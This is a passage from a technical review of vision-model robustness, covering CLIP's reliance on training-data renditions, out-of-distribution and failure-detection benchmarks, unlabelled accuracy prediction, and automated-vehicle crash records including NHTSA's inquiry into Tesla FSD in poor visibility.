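|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
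| Without images similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Without images similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Removing 8.3 million images similar to the test images, about 4% of the data, lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points and hardly changed it on photographs, so similar images matter. But the model trained without them still scored 44.78% on sketches, while the line used to measure effective robustness predicts only about 14% for an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage comes mostly from something other than similar images, and they suggested the scale and diversity of its data.

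The experiment could not test the third claim. The researchers acknowledge that they removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of other things in place. To remove every sketch, they would have needed a nearly perfect sketch detector and would have had to decide whether borderline cases such as tattoos counted.

### A training set without drawings

A year later, several of the same researchers tried this. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted images by texture. It classed photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine texture as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture as renditions. It classed collages, pictures of text and other mixtures as ambiguous.

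They labelled 19,000 random LAION images, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images classed as natural really were natural, and likewise for renditions. Because the thresholds were so strict, they set aside about 127 million of the just under 200 million images they started with. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

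By the classifiers' counts, the earlier pruning had missed about three-quarters of the renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the images before the pruning removed the 12.4 million similar images, and at least 6.4% of the images that remained.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained many images from the wrong domain. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the cleaned tests.

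| Training set | Five natural tests | Seven rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| The same, with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| The same, with 16 million swapped | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. On most rendition tests, the ratio of the two models' accuracies stayed near 0.4 for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone did not close the gap.

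LAION-Natural also has fewer ambiguous images than the random sample, because the strict classifier excluded most of them. That difference doesn't appear to explain the drop in accuracy, since swapping in 13 million renditions in the mixed sets, without any ambiguous images, was enough to bring accuracy back to 40.78%.

This is strong evidence that the condition was in the pretraining data and that much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results don't fully support their stronger claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". A model trained on almost no renditions still got nearly 18% right, whereas guessing would score around 1% or less on most of these tests because they have hundreds of classes.

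The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Removing similar images from the training data lowered scores on sketches by about 5 points, and removing the whole style lowered scores on renditions by about 22 points, although the tests and the amounts of data differed. CLIP seems not to need a close match for each test sketch, but to do much worse after training without any drawings.

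### Splitting the test data by alignment

These two audits tested CLIP without fine-tuning. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether methods that fine-tune CLIP learn anything general from the training domains or mostly draw on what the network had already learned. For each test image I, they took a phrase T with the correct class, such as "a photo of a car", and measured how close the two were before fine-tuning:

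AlignmentScore(I, T) = ⟨f_I(I), f_T(T)⟩ / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖)

This is the same cosine as before, but between an image and words, where f_I and f_T are CLIP's embeddings of the two. Teterwak and colleagues computed it for five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many of their labels were wrong, and above 0.40, because the images often contained the object's name in writing. They split the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of fine-tuned models began to rise steeply.

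The table gives average accuracy in per cent. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, MPA averages versions of the network from one training run, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned network with the original. The reference model in the last row was fine-tuned on images from every domain, including the test domain.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
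| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features. Alignment clearly predicts accuracy, but the results in the table are less negative for current methods than this conclusion suggests. The reference model also loses 15.2 points on the poorly aligned images, so more than half of CLIPood's 27.6-point fall may come from those images being harder. CLIPood also improved on plain CLIP more on the poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on the well-aligned ones (5.7), though it had more room to improve there.

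The poorly aligned wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita account for about two-thirds of the average gap between CLIPood and the reference model. CLIPood scored 19.9% on them, and the reference model scored 83.2%. CLIPood was ahead on the poorly aligned everyday objects of OfficeHome, with 63.9% against 61.9%. ERM's low scores may partly reflect its settings, since the team used the values that each method's developers recommended instead of searching for values under one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's selection rules.

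Teterwak and colleagues call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the alignment score can't establish whether an image had a counterpart in the pretraining data. A poorly aligned picture may have had no counterpart in LAION, or its counterparts may have had captions about something else. An object's small size can also lower the score. The poorly aligned car pictures in one domain often showed historical architecture, probably with a small car somewhere in the street. The similarity between each test image and its closest match in LAION only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. The split therefore picks out images that the pretrained network had not learned to match with their class names, but it establishes none of the three claims about exposure.

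### Pretrained weights with and without labels

Most DomainBed experiments start from a smaller network pretrained on ImageNet with its class labels. Yu and colleagues suspected that these supervised weights leak information about test domains made up of similar photographs. To check, they trained only the network's last layer on the benchmark's training domains and compared the result with a network they fine-tuned throughout. The first relies more on pretraining and less on the training domains. They repeated the comparison with self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

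| Test | Pretraining on ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | With labels | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | With labels | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| OfficeHome, average of four domains | With labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome, average of four domains | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |

With supervised weights, training the whole network didn't help on photos or OfficeHome, but it helped a lot on sketches, which are much less like ImageNet. With self-supervised weights, it also helped on OfficeHome. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using self-supervised weights, or no pretraining, to compare methods.

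The comparison shows that features learned from labelled photographs are very useful for classifying other photographs. Nobody searched ImageNet for the test images, so we can't conclude from the comparison that they were there. Yu and colleagues also mention a theoretical result that fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, which is another possible explanation. MoCo-v2's self-supervised weights were also learned from ImageNet's photographs, so using them removes only the exposure to labels.

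As further evidence, Yu and colleagues compared how ten methods rank when they start from pretrained weights with how they rank when trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.261 for supervised weights, and 0.576 and 0.600 for two sets of self-supervised weights. The self-supervised correlations are higher, as expected, but with only ten methods a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three does. The recommendation still makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what a method learns from its training domains, provided the resulting score isn't treated as a test on unfamiliar photographs.

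### Night and bad weather in web data

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted the night or bad-weather images in a web-scale dataset, or retrained a model without them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) came closest in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and weather. The search shows that such conditions occur in LAION, but not how often or how much they contribute to any score.

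The method used for renditions could probably be adapted to night. Researchers would label a few thousand web images as day, night or ambiguous, train a strict classifier on them, and then train CLIP with and without the night images. Hashemi and colleagues' success in sorting BDD100K suggests that such sorting is feasible for street scenes. Web images would be harder to sort because they include sunsets and photographs taken indoors or with flash. Making an existing model unlearn a condition, as *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) does with some of CLIP's domains, might take less compute, but traces of the condition could remain.

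An audit would need to check what the night images show as well as count them. *MariData* (2026) describes 7,000 images of the sea, 703 of them taken at night. Most of the night images show coasts and harbours under bright artificial lights, and a program trained on them to turn day images into night images produced visible errors. A web collection could likewise contain millions of images of lit shopping streets and very few of unlit country roads.

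Outsiders can't run such an audit on commercial models whose pretraining data are secret, and can at most test the models' behaviour. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open vision-language models on popular benchmarks and found that existing detection methods missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. Their method alters the test questions and images in a controlled way and checks whether accuracy drops sharply. This can reveal exposure to a particular benchmark, but it would not flag a model that had learned from millions of other night photographs.

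### Exposure as a route to reliability

A carmaker that wants its system to work at night can defend pretraining on night images, because a model that has learned from web images to recognise cars at night should also recognise them on the road. Yu and colleagues accept this argument and say that anyone who wants the best test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Likewise, the CLIP models trained with renditions are the better choice for classifying drawings.

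Exposure to night is a weaker reason to trust the model in conditions that its training data lacked. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of images, in sets of comparable size, to measure how much exposure to some styles helps with another. Trained almost only on natural photographs, CLIP classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. With clip art, paintings and other styles included, but no sketches, it classified 30.1% correctly. Including sketches of the tested classes as well raised this to 44.3%, so the variety of other styles alone closed about two-fifths of the gap between the lowest and highest results.

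When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the benchmark's classes to CLIP's training data and tested it on sketches of the others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. They suspected that CLIP had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had been trained on as sketches. Replacing the training sketches with sketches of objects outside the benchmark raised accuracy to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

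*LAION-C* gives a more favourable result for wide pretraining. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. Most of the 58 models they tested did much worse on these than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Some models can therefore evidently cope with distortions that are rare or absent in their training data. ImageNet-C would not have identified these models, because scores on it had levelled off, while scores on LAION-C varied widely.

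The benefits of varied training data also have limits that are hard to predict. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, adding other styles helped with clip art and sketches but not with Quickdraw, a set of very rough doodles. A carmaker whose model does well at night therefore has some reason to hope it will work in fog, but would still have to test it there.

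## Tests of whether a model's failures can be detected or predicted

A car's vision system that makes mistakes at night may still be safe to use if the car can detect when a mistake is likely, then slow down or alert the driver. Failure detection identifies likely mistakes one image at a time. Performance prediction estimates a model's accuracy on a whole set of new images before anyone has labelled them.

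### The maximum softmax probability

The simplest failure detector uses numbers that a classifier already produces. For each class k, the network computes a score z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The table gives made-up logits for a three-class classifier.

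| Photograph | Logits (car, lorry, bicycle) | Probabilities | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car by day | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 |
| Car at night, under a street lamp | 3, 0, −1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 |
| Blurred vehicle at night | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 0.547 |

If the detector flags every image with an MSP below 0.7, it flags only the blurred vehicle.

Right predictions tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than wrong ones, so the MSP is useful for ranking predictions. But an MSP of 0.936 doesn't mean that a prediction has a 93.6% chance of being right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 91%. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 80% for wrong predictions.

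The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three right predictions have MSPs of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.55, and two wrong ones have 0.60 and 0.45. The right prediction scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROCs of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

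AUROC doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method could raise its AUROC by causing extra mistakes that are easy to detect. They recommend ranking the predictions from most to least confident, computing the error rate among those kept at each cut-off, and averaging these rates. If the third of four predictions is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.15. If the wrong prediction were ranked last, the average would be 0.06. Extra mistakes raise this average even when they are easy to detect.

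### New classes and likely errors

Researchers have built OOD detection benchmarks for two goals, which require different answers on some images. In new-class detection, the detector should flag only objects from classes absent from training, while in failure detection it should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. The table applies both goals to a classifier trained on cars, lorries and bicycles.

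| Photograph | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car by day | car | pass | pass |
| Car at night | car | pass | pass |
| Car at night | lorry | pass | flag |
| Deer | bicycle | flag | flag |

The goals of detecting new classes and catching the classifier's failures conflict when the classifier mistakes a car for a lorry. A failure detector should flag the car, but a new-class benchmark rewards the detector for accepting it, because cars are a known class. Jaeger and colleagues object that the stated purpose of most OOD detection research is to catch the classifier's failures, but the research then measures something else.

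A correctly recognised car at night should pass under both goals, but a detector sensitive to appearance may reject it. Max-Logit, for example, uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability. In the first table, the largest logit falls from 4 by day to 3 under the street lamp, so a threshold of 3.5 would flag the night photograph. The MSP stays the same because it depends only on the differences between logits, and all three logits are lower by the same amount at night.

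Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images whose appearance has changed but whose classes have not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry dog as a dog that the system should recognise, whereas *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) counts ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images as OOD inputs to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes of appearance make the task impossible even though the classes stay the same, and that there is no agreed boundary between these and harmless changes. Whether a car's detector should flag night images depends on whether the car's makers claim that it is safe at night.

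Flagging unfamiliar images can catch some errors. Keser and colleagues trained segmentation models on Cityscapes, a dataset of European streets, and tested them on Indian roads. When they kept only the quarter of the test images most like the training images, one model's mean IoU rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The filter removed harder images, but discarding three-quarters of the test set raised the score by less than 6 points.

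### New classes without a change of appearance

Many benchmarks take their new classes from a different source than the known ones, so a detector can do well by responding to the style of the pictures. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to prevent this. The known classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, and the new ones came from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same procedure.

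ImageNet-OOD excludes broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". It also excludes all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways ("herbivore" includes cattle). Choosing classes that people could tell apart from the known ones then took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled images took another six. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because it has no animals, it can't test whether a detector would flag a deer on the road.

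Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, for five of the detectors. ViM, ASH-B and KNN use the features in a network's last hidden layer. OpenImage-O is an earlier dataset of new classes from a different source.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes against sketches of known ones | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
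|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 81.0 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, that lead disappeared, and the best of the nine detectors beat MSP by less than a point. In the sketch test, a detector should flag photographs of new classes and pass sketches of known ones. Every detector did worse than chance, meaning it was more likely to flag the sketches than the photographs. None beat MSP at detecting failures on any of the five pairs of datasets. Jaeger and colleagues had also found that a simple softmax score worked best overall, in tests that included the wildlife photographs and tissue slides from WILDS.

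Max-Logit did slightly better than MSP on new classes but worse on failures. The AUROC for new classes is a weighted average of two others, where a is the classifier's accuracy on known classes:

AUROC(known, new) = a × AUROC(known and right, new) + (1 − a) × AUROC(known but wrong, new)

Replacing MSP with Max-Logit lowered the first AUROC on the right-hand side from 86.9% to 86.3% and raised the second from 54.7% to 61.8%. Max-Logit's entire gain therefore came from giving higher scores to images that the classifier had misclassified. This helps in a new-class test, because those images belong to known classes, but in a car it would let more mistakes through.

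Two smaller experiments show how strongly the detectors respond to appearance. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. The photograph's ViM score had been higher than those of 99% of the new-class images, but after the zoom it was higher than only 61.6% of them. The team also applied detectors to untrained networks with random weights. These detectors still tended to flag blurred images and pass noisy ones, but performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD.

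The results in the last table of this work come closest to covering the case of a car that a model correctly recognises at night. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs rejected (%) | Corrupted photographs rejected (%) | Artistic images rejected (%) |
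|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

The detector ViM rejected 85.3% of the corrupted photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly. MSP did best of the four detectors but still rejected more than half of them. The corruptions, such as noise and blur, are only a rough substitute for night.

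The 13 networks were all convolutional and trained on ImageNet, but later work has found similar problems. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested whether detectors could separate unusual-looking images of known classes from ordinary images of new ones. Existing detectors had AUROCs of about 50% to 69%, and the paper's own method reached about 80%. However, newer detectors sometimes beat MSP at finding new classes. In a test with corrupted images in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), an existing method called SCALE averaged 71.6%, compared with 63.4% for MSP.

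### Detectors that measure something else

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better scoring formulas can't solve the problem. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

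Their argument is stronger against using MSP to detect new classes than against using it to detect failures. They object that MSP measures uncertainty about the label, not whether an image comes from another distribution. A failure detector should measure uncertainty about the label when the image shows an ambiguous pair of tail lights. But this doesn't help with confident mistakes, which known classes can also cause. *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport* (2022) compared day and night photographs of common objects and found that bicycles at night matched daytime motorcycles more closely than they matched daytime bicycles. If a classifier's features overlap in the same way, it may confidently label a bicycle at night as a motorcycle, and a detector that looks for unusual features may not flag the image.

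### Grading the two kinds of change

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps the differences in appearance that ImageNet-OOD removes, and measures them separately from differences in class. The researchers multiply CLIP's embedding of an image by a matrix and split the result into a content half and a style half. They trained the matrix on pairs of phrases that differ only in style, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog", or only in content, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", so that each difference appears in the corresponding half. Because CLIP gives matching images and phrases similar embeddings, the same matrix also works for images.

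For each image in ImageNet-21K, they computed the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in each half. They then divided the images into eight levels of content change and eight of style change, making 64 groups, and tested detectors on each group.

Most detectors responded mainly to content. For MSP, AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level of content change and fell by 2.0 points per level of style change. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, was an exception, and its AUROC rose by only 1.3 points per level of content change. ImageNet-21K has few extreme styles, so the researchers also generated pictures in styles such as papercut. On these, the AUROC of many detectors rose as the style became more unusual, which suggests that the style itself triggered them.

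The graded benchmark changes the style only of images that the detector is supposed to flag, so it can't measure how often a detector wrongly rejects a known class in a new style, such as a recognisable car at night. Its results therefore don't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, who found detectors more sensitive to appearance than to new classes.

### Harder classes and CLIP

CLIP-based detectors do so well on older benchmarks that the scores hardly separate them. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, therefore made three harder tests:

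- *ImageNet-X* splits closely related ImageNet classes into known and new ones. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are new. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, had earlier graded new classes by their similarity to the known ones.
- *ImageNet-FS-X* adds artistic, corrupted and newly collected images to both the known and the new classes.
- *Wilds-FS-X* does the same with wildlife photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years.

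The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of the nine detectors. MCM uses only the similarity between an image and the names of the known classes. The other three also use phrases that stand for unknown objects, and NegPrompt learns its phrases from a few training images per class.

| Detector | Older benchmark | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
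| NegLabel | 94.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

Adding the label-preserving shifts lowered the AUROC of all nine detectors by 3.7 to 7.3 points but left their ranking almost unchanged. Changing the subject of the images had a much larger effect. NegPrompt was the best detector on ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X but the worst on the wildlife photographs. On the satellite images, no detector did much better than chance.

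Noda and colleagues tested only new-class detection, and the wildlife results show why that isn't enough. Without extra training, CLIP correctly named only 14.7% of the known animals in photographs from new cameras. MCM's AUROC was 76.4%, but this test counts accepting a known animal as correct even when CLIP has misnamed it, as it had for most of them. Training on a few images raised accuracy to as much as 43.1%, yet none of the detectors trained this way matched MCM's AUROC. A model that scores worse on this benchmark would therefore be more useful to a ranger who wants correct names.

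### Predicting accuracy without labels

Flagging single images doesn't tell a carmaker which of its models will work best in a new city. If it has unlabelled footage from there, it can try to predict each model's accuracy. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled images from familiar conditions. Suppose a model gets 90% of these right. ATC finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of the labelled images. If the model exceeds that level on only 72% of the new images, ATC predicts 72% accuracy.

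*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The shifts included artificial corruptions and changes of style, background, camera, time, region and demographic group. For each dataset, the study ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. It called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

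The table gives results for ATC, Agreement and COT. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COT compares the mix of predicted labels on the new data with the mix of true labels on the familiar data.

| Test data | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
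| ImageNet-C | severe corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4 |
| Satellite images | time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs | camera | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Tissue slides | hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men | demographic group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| X-rays of ill women | demographic group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that prediction works for artificial corruptions but generally fails for natural shifts. Their results only partly support this, since nine methods worked on NICO++, whose real photographs include a "dim" domain, and only four worked on the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The Agreement method ranked the models partly in reverse on the tissue slides, where Miller and colleagues had found no precise linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. This makes sense because Agreement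 relies on a similar regularity across models.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on demographic groups to spurious correlations. In the face dataset, most blond people in the training images are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Any method that relies on confidence then predicts poorly. To check this explanation, they tested five of the methods on one class at a time in PACS, where no such correlation was involved, and prediction worked fairly well.

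COT's strongly negative result probably has another cause. Every person in that test is blond, so a perfect model would predict "blond" every time. The familiar data has a very different mix of labels, and COT estimates lower accuracy when a model's predictions differ from that mix. Better models therefore get lower estimates on this test. The check on PACS didn't include COT, so it can't rule out this explanation.

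Even a perfect rank correlation leaves the models' true accuracy unknown. If a method predicts accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80% for three models whose true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%, the rank correlation is 1. A carmaker could use the ranking to choose the best of the three models, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to drive at night.

### What a detection score supports at night

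A detector's score on mixed day and night images can be misleading. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 daytime images and 40 on 100 night images. A light meter that flags every night image would have an AUROC of 70%, because most of the mistakes happen at night. On night images alone, its AUROC would be 50%, which is no better than chance. Researchers have to score a detector on night images only to find out whether it can separate good from bad predictions at night.

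*Semantic Prism* (2026) compared two ways of detecting the errors of a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, using its predictions for 406 ACDC images of fog, night, rain and snow. MSP had an AUROC of 89.0%, and the paper's own method had 90.8%. Both scores are good, but they cover all four conditions together, so neither can be taken as the score for night. Some confident errors also received a low risk score.

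A high score on one shift is also weak evidence of a high score on another. Keser and colleagues' best detector flagged every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of ACDC's real rain images, at a threshold that accepted 95% of images from normal conditions. Li and colleagues found one reason this can happen. When they kept only the features that best separated ImageNet-OOD from the known classes, detection improved on ImageNet-OOD but worsened on pictures of textures and of plants and animals.

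If a detector separates right from wrong predictions on night images from a carmaker's own roads and camera, the carmaker has good reason to use it with that classifier on similar nights. The carmaker still has to set the detector's threshold with labelled night images, since a threshold chosen by day may reject many correct predictions after dark. The test images also have to include cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. For example, if a model has learned to label vehicles in the dark as cars, its detector could score very well on a night test with hardly any lorries.

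## Records from deployed systems and what a reliability claim needs

Crash records cover the whole car in ordinary traffic, including all its sensors, its planner and often a human driver. They are closer than benchmarks to what a carmaker or regulator wants to know. But nobody controls the conditions in which crashes happen, so it is hard to say how much of any difference between day and night crash rates is due to the light.

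### Crashes at dawn, dusk and night

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) studied 548 California crashes of highly automated vehicles, which are meant to drive themselves within set conditions. They matched each one with five crashes of human-driven cars that happened at the same place or a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road and day of the week, and at the same time of day. They fitted a regression to find which circumstances were more common in the automated crashes. The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.55 to 10.79.

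In their abstract, Abdel-Aty and Ding take this to mean that automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers at dawn and dusk. Their design can't show that, because it includes only crashes. Write r for crashes per mile and m for miles driven, with A for automated vehicles and H for human drivers. Without matching, the odds ratio is a product of relative risk and relative exposure:

OR = [r_A(dusk)/r_A(other) ÷ r_H(dusk)/r_H(other)] × [m_A(dusk)/m_A(other) ÷ m_H(dusk)/m_H(other)]

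Suppose dusk adds no risk for anyone, but automated vehicles do 20% of their driving then and people do 5% of theirs. The odds ratio would be (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or 4.75, even with no difference in safety.

Matching by time of day should remove most of this problem, but it also removes most of the contrast in light, since two crashes at the same hour usually happen in similar light. The estimate then depends on crashes whose recorded light differs because of the season (six in the evening is dark in December and bright in June) or because two people described the same light differently in their reports.

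The counts are also small. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement reports that 2.55% of the 548 automated crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the roughly 35,000 human-driven crashes they had collected. These raw shares give an odds ratio of about 0.5, whereas the analysis after matching and adjustment gives a fivefold increase. There may be a good reason for the reversal, but readers can't trace it because the supplement doesn't give the share for the matched human crashes. The regression also adjusts for the type and severity of each crash, which are partly results of the crash, and adjusting for results can distort an estimate. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras adapt slowly to changing light, which is plausible, but about 14 crashes are weak evidence for it.

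Darkness is not among the 11 variables they found significant. About 118 of the automated crashes happened in the dark on lit roads and two on unlit roads. Two crashes are too few to support any conclusion about country roads at night, where companies may have driven very little.

Simple crash rates don't settle the matter either. The supplement lists 150 automated crashes in about 6 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles, and 187,211 human-driver crashes in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million (the printed rate of 0.05 is ten times too low). The automated rate looks nearly 50 times as high. However, the human figures come from a report on fatal and injury crashes, while about two-thirds of the 548 automated crashes injured nobody. Automated vehicles also crashed mostly on city streets and at junctions, while the human mileage includes motorways. Abdel-Aty and Ding call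 a direct comparison "not viable" because exposure is so unequal, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that automated vehicles are generally safer.

The vehicle's own system was not always driving. In the full data, automated vehicles rear-ended human-driven cars 67 times, and a person was driving the automated vehicle in 72% of these cases. Many automated vehicles carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light and so doesn't need daylight. A camera benchmark could therefore be a poor guide to their crashes even if the crash data were perfect.

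### The inquiry into Tesla's warnings

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, uses only cameras, while other companies add radar or lidar, according to Newsday, so an inquiry into FSD bears more directly on vision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had found nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then moved the inquiry to a more serious stage, an engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

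The alleged defect is in failure detection. NHTSA wants to know whether the car detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla has since changed the detection system, but by its own analysis the change might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

We can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in such conditions. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes are missing, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling. Still, the cases show something an average score doesn't, which is that the vision system and its warning can fail together in poor visibility, on public roads and in customers' cars.

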